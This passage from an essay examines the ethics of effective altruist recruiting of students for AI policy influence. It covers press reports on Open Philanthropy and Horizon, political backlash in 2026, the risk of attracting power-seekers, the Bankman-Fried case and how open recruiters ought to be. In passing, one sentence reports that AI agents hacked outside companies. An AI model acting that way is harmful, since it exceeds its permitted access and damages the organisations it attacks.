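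The other reply is that recruits may not need 20 years. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board about seven years after graduating, and government bodies for AI are so new that few people have much seniority in them. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) quotes a participant in the nine-month program who had expected the move into policy to take years but made it "within months". At a 20 percent annual discount rate, influence gained in four years is worth nearly half as much as influence today.

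This reply is convincing about junior posts, but people in those posts have little discretion. A 25-year-old analyst at an AI institute can do excellent work and brief influential people, and so can a 25-year-old researcher. If timelines are short, then, the influence and talent rationales lead to recruiting much the same people, those who are nearly ready to start. A campus organiser who took March 2028 seriously would spend less time on first-years and more on doctoral students, who could be working in a Senate office soon after they finish.

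## Public distrust, ambitious recruits and legitimacy

The sixth premise is that the benefits of recruiting for influence outweigh its drawbacks, including public distrust and the sort of person it attracts. A group that recruits only for research ability mostly avoids these drawbacks. If a former member finds a flaw in a safety test, other engineers can check the finding, regardless of who funded the reading group. An adviser who tells a minister to delay a new AI model needs the minister's trust, and may not get it if the minister has read that a private foundation cultivates future officials.

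### The 2023 reports on campuses and Congress

In July 2023 the Washington Post described AI safety recruiting at Stanford and other universities. It reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on "a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI". A new fellowship could pay student leaders as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. According to the Post, the plan was for young people to "filter into top companies and agitate for change from the inside".

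In a reply on the EA Forum, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff said the foundation had spent roughly half a billion dollars on AI over eight years, and that less than 5 percent of it, or under $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. Only an organiser who took a year off to work full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000. One American organiser's typical budget was about $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat.

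That budget is too small for a half-billion-dollar campaign to recruit students. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about motive, and the small sums hardly help, since recruiting students is attractive because a little money now may buy a lot of influence later.

Later that year, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon, which places technical experts in government, was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay more than a dozen fellows already in Washington. The critics it quoted were in effect alleging infiltration, though they didn't use that word. Tim Stretton, of a group that monitors government ethics, spoke of the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, of "planting various people in various places".

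Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked. It also showed that Open Philanthropy had ties to the companies Congress might regulate: Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It didn't show that any fellow had changed a bill to suit a funder. Senators' offices said the senators made the decisions, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from the investment to charity.

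All of these replies came from people with a stake in the matter. Horizon says it doesn't select fellows for their beliefs, but in a 2022 document Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy also welcomed "ideological diversity" in that document, so it is weak evidence of screening, but it gave critics a reason to keep questioning Horizon's assurance.

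### Attacks from the White House and from the left

*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the money behind hundreds of organisations to a few donors. As a sign that the money had influenced public opinion, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

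The funding is real, and most of it is publicly disclosed. The claim that it caused the distrust is unproven, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides the number of AI safety charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, not the extinction risks that concerned the donors. His reply now looks weaker. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 a Politico poll had found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then AI agents had hacked outside companies and the heads of the leading labs had themselves called for a slowdown, and these events seem enough to explain the poll result.

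The same month, several officials attacked the movement by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". A political adviser to Trump then wrote a memo that circulated in the White House and that Axios obtained. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and cared more about shrimp than about families.

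Critics on the left make nearly the opposite objection. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, describes the movement as a justification for Silicon Valley's oligarchs. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants others to lead the opposition to AI companies. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists.

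Students are now hearing these charges on campus. In October 2026 the *Stanford Review*, a student publication, alleged that effective altruists had planned that summer's campaign for an AI slowdown. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026) supports this with the careers, donations and funders of people who helped with an open letter from lab employees. One of them, Page Hedley, has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, but Hedley was a director there from 2024, after Bankman-Fried's company had collapsed. The links show that many of these people know one another and share funders, but not that anyone planned the campaign.

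Individual recruits can expect the same treatment. A week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accused him of having belonged to an organised ideological group before he joined either lab. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere. Stemming from a long-held belief doesn't make them false. But readers who took Coxon for an ordinary programmer alarmed by what he saw at work may give his warning less weight once they hear that he was worried before he arrived.

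### Whether the backlash reduced the influence

The clearest loss came in April 2026, when Collin Burns left the top job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI-testing body, within a week of his appointment. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), citing the Washington Post's sources, reports that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Axios reported a smaller loss of access, in which Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump and White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird".

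Both men ran into trouble over Anthropic. None of these reports names anyone who lost a post for joining a student group. An administration that opposes AI regulation would probably have attacked anyone who campaigned for it, wherever they had studied.

The attacks had little visible effect in Congress. Members of both parties wrote to House leaders asking for AI guardrails the same week the Pentagon posted its slogan, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). A month later Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative, advertised for a fellow to work only on AI, apparently the first that any House member had recruited directly for their own staff. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, expects others to follow. Moran's method also avoids Stretton's objection, because the office itself chooses the expert.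 The Federation of American Scientists announced a new group of AI safety policy fellows the same month in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026).

Zachary Robinson, who runs CEA, says the effective altruism movement is growing again. "We're on an up right now," he told the news agency AFP, pointing to attendance at a conference in New York (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Robinson has an interest in saying so, and conference attendance is a poor measure of whether governments will hire the attendees.

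A few weeks of evidence can't show how today's students will fare when they apply for senior posts. The danger is that the effective altruist label becomes partisan. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. If Republicans held the White House half the time and their administrations rejected anyone connected to the movement, recruits would have roughly half the chance of getting an appointed federal post. This would not affect their chance of getting a research job at a university or a lab.

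### Attracting people who want power

A group that tells students they may one day run the country will attract students with that ambition. One contributor to the EA Forum was sad to hear that some university groups seemed to court "ambitious prestige-chasers", and thought it short-sighted to fill the next generation of a movement with people "light on values and strong on politics". The contributor had never belonged to a university group and was reacting to other people's reports, so this is a prediction about the effects of such recruiting.

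The prediction is worth taking seriously because people who mainly want power can be a minority of a group's members but a majority of those who reach high office. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of a group's 100 members mainly want power, and that each of them is five times as likely to reach high office as each of the other 90. Then they will make up about 36 percent of the members who reach high office. If the group's advertising raises their number to 30 of the 100, the figure is about 68 percent.

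Recruiters following the influence rationale can't simply avoid ambitious students, because ambition is one of the best predictors of who will reach office. They also can't easily test for sincerity, as they could test mathematical ability with a hard problem. Any student can claim to be concerned about AI, and one who wants introductions to powerful people has a reason to do so.

Some groups' recruiting methods may make this worse. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* argues that student groups that try to engage as many newcomers as possible drive away excellent people, often the ones the movement most needs. If a sales pitch puts off careful, sceptical students more than ambitious ones, it selects for ambition over careful judgment.

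Supporters can reply that wanting power isn't the same as meaning to misuse it, and that every party and company has to promote ambitious people. This is true, and a group that refused them would have almost no influence. But parties have decades to watch how someone treats colleagues and money before offering them a ministry, while a student group has only a few terms. The sensible response is to look for evidence that requires some sacrifice from the student, such as dull work done reliably for no credit, and to give nobody large sums or authority merely for having joined early.

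### Sam Bankman-Fried

In 2012 William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, met Sam Bankman-Fried, then an MIT student, and encouraged him to take a highly paid job and give away much of his income. Effective altruists call this earning to give, and the Post notes that they initially urged top graduates to choose it over public service. Bankman-Fried became a trader, then founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX. A decade after that meeting, he was one of the movement's two main donors.

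FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had let Alameda spend FTX customers' money, and more than $8 billion of it was missing. A jury convicted him of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Until that month he looked like the best recruit any campus organiser had found. He had reached a position of influence in about ten years, much faster than a senator would. He was still giving to the movement's causes, so a survey of dropouts would have counted him as a success. The formula for an influence recruit's value also leaves out what happened next, because it treats power only as a benefit, when a powerful person can also do great harm. If nine powerful recruits each do one unit of good and the tenth does ten units of harm, the programme has done more harm than good.

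FTX's collapse also harmed people who had never met its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. eNCA reports that effective altruism grew steadily until 2022 and that the collapse badly damaged it. Four years later, the movement's organisations are still losing goodwill over the scandal. Jacobin reports "considerable uproar" after Manifund, which raises money for the movement's projects, hired Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive and a convicted fraudster.

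Bankman-Fried's case shows that a recruit can keep the movement's stated aims and gain power without benefiting it, but it can't show how often this happens. Suppose ten recruits had reached comparable wealth or power and only he had done great harm. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of such harm would run from about 0.3 percent to 45 percent, so it could be anything from rare to nearly as likely as not. His case is also widely remembered because the outcome was extreme.

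The case also does not show that recruitment caused the fraud. Trading firms hire many MIT graduates, and Bankman-Fried might have become a dishonest trader without MacAskill's advice. If so, the advice did less harm to FTX's customers than it seems. The damage to effective altruism's reputation is easier to attribute to recruitment, because it came from Bankman-Fried being the movement's most famous member.

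A dishonest researcher could do damage too, but other researchers can try to repeat their experiments. Bankman-Fried's admirers had no comparable way to check his accounts, and organisations that depended on his money had little reason to press him for access.

### The democratic objection

Someone might think the practice wrong even if every recruit is honest. In a democracy, citizens are supposed to have roughly equal say over who governs them and how. A foundation that picks out likely officials at 19, pays for their reading groups and retreats, and helps them into useful jobs has more say than other citizens, and voters can't remove it. Lobbyists also have unequal access, but a minister who meets one knows whose interests the lobbyist represents. Influence that began in a student club twenty years earlier is much harder to see, perhaps even for the minister.

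The objection is stronger when the recruiters are alike. Leaders already come disproportionately from a few universities, and a movement that recruits there narrows the group further. In the survey Forlini cites, 69 percent of effective altruists were men and 75 percent were white. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, contrast the field's "elite-led project" with public movements such as environmentalism, and repeat other scholars' description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture". They also stress how widely one donor's preferences shaped the field. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given it $330 million, which paid for training, conferences, research and new organisations.

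The natural reply is that many other institutions also recruit young people. Political parties have youth wings, churches send chaplains to universities, unions sign up apprentices, and banks buy students dinner. Many of these recruiters hope to shape people who will later hold power, as Teach For America does. A student whom no AI safety group approaches will still be influenced by others, and a law firm or technology company with more money to spend on recruiting may reach them first.

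Defenders of the objection could point out that a party must win votes and a union's members can elect new leaders, whereas a foundation answers to its donors. But banks don't answer to voters either, and many churches don't elect their leaders. The familiar recruiters are alike mainly in that people know what they are, so a student who joins the Young Conservatives isn't surprised that the party hopes for something in return.

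### What recruiters could say openly

This suggests testing whether recruiters could continue the practice after telling the students, their later employers and the public everything about it. Immanuel Kant proposed something similar in 1795, when he argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. A policy can pass this test even if it is unpopular. Many people dislike the Federalist Society, for example, but it has operated openly and done very well.

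Recruiters owe students the most candour, because students may change their careers as a result. In September 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, who had helped organise Stanford's AI safety group, emailed students about a seminar on AI safety. Mukobi offered free bubble tea and warned of possible human extinction, but according to the Post didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future should be a top priority. In an earlier blog post Mukobi had described a plan to "funnel" the most promising students onwards and, to protect the group's reputation, to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

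The omission in the email is defensible. People can worry about AI without being effective altruists, as Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who teaches a class on human extinction, told the Post. Mukobi had also made the plan public. The decision about professors is harder to defend, because students deciding whether to believe an alarming claim would benefit from meeting experts who reject it. The Post easily found one in Paul Edwards, who teaches the class with Luby. He thought climate change was the bigger threat and said "not happening" when asked whether AI could seize the computers it would need to end humanity.

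Organisers may not be fully candid with themselves about their aims. A former president of a university EA group recalls in *university ea groups need fixing* feeling like a failure for not having convinced any participants, despite knowing that this wasn't necessarily the goal. CEA gave its pilot groups a target number of "highly engaged" members. A student who meets an organiser for a friendly chat about career plans deserves to know that the organiser may have a target.

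The necessary disclosure is short. It would name the funder and explain that the group works at this university partly because its graduates often gain power, and that the organisers hope members will change their careers. Most students would probably not mind and would attend anyway. CEA has already published the awkward part about power, since it defined a top university by its graduates' later influence. The movement is franker in its documents for organisers and donors than in its invitations to students.

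Whether recruits should tell employers about a connection depends on whether it continues. Nobody expects a civil servant to declare a reading group they attended at 19, but the case is different when a foundation is paying someone's salary. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon named its fellows on its website, which meets part of that demand, but its director didn't answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. The RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent a proposal for licensing advanced AI to other policy groups and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft wasn't final. That is a normal reason, but such a request looks terrible when a newspaper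 reports it.

Early disclosure also protects recruits, because critics can't expose views that are already public. Goertzel's article about Coxon would have had no point if the original story had included Coxon's earlier views. Anthropic shows the drawback of not disclosing early. Its leaders say they aren't effective altruists, and they may well be right, but their opponents treat the denials as another thing to investigate.

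But disclosure can damage a career under a hostile government. Burns lost his post over an employer that was no secret, and a candidate who declared a connection with effective altruism might never get an interview. A recruiter who cares only about influence would advise students to leave the group off their CVs and keep quiet about AI until they had been promoted. That advice fails the test because it works only while employers and voters don't know about it. Some of the young academics on Olin's fellowships hid their views until they had tenure, which is forgivable in someone protecting a job. But a funder who makes such silence part of the plan can no longer claim to recruit as a church does.
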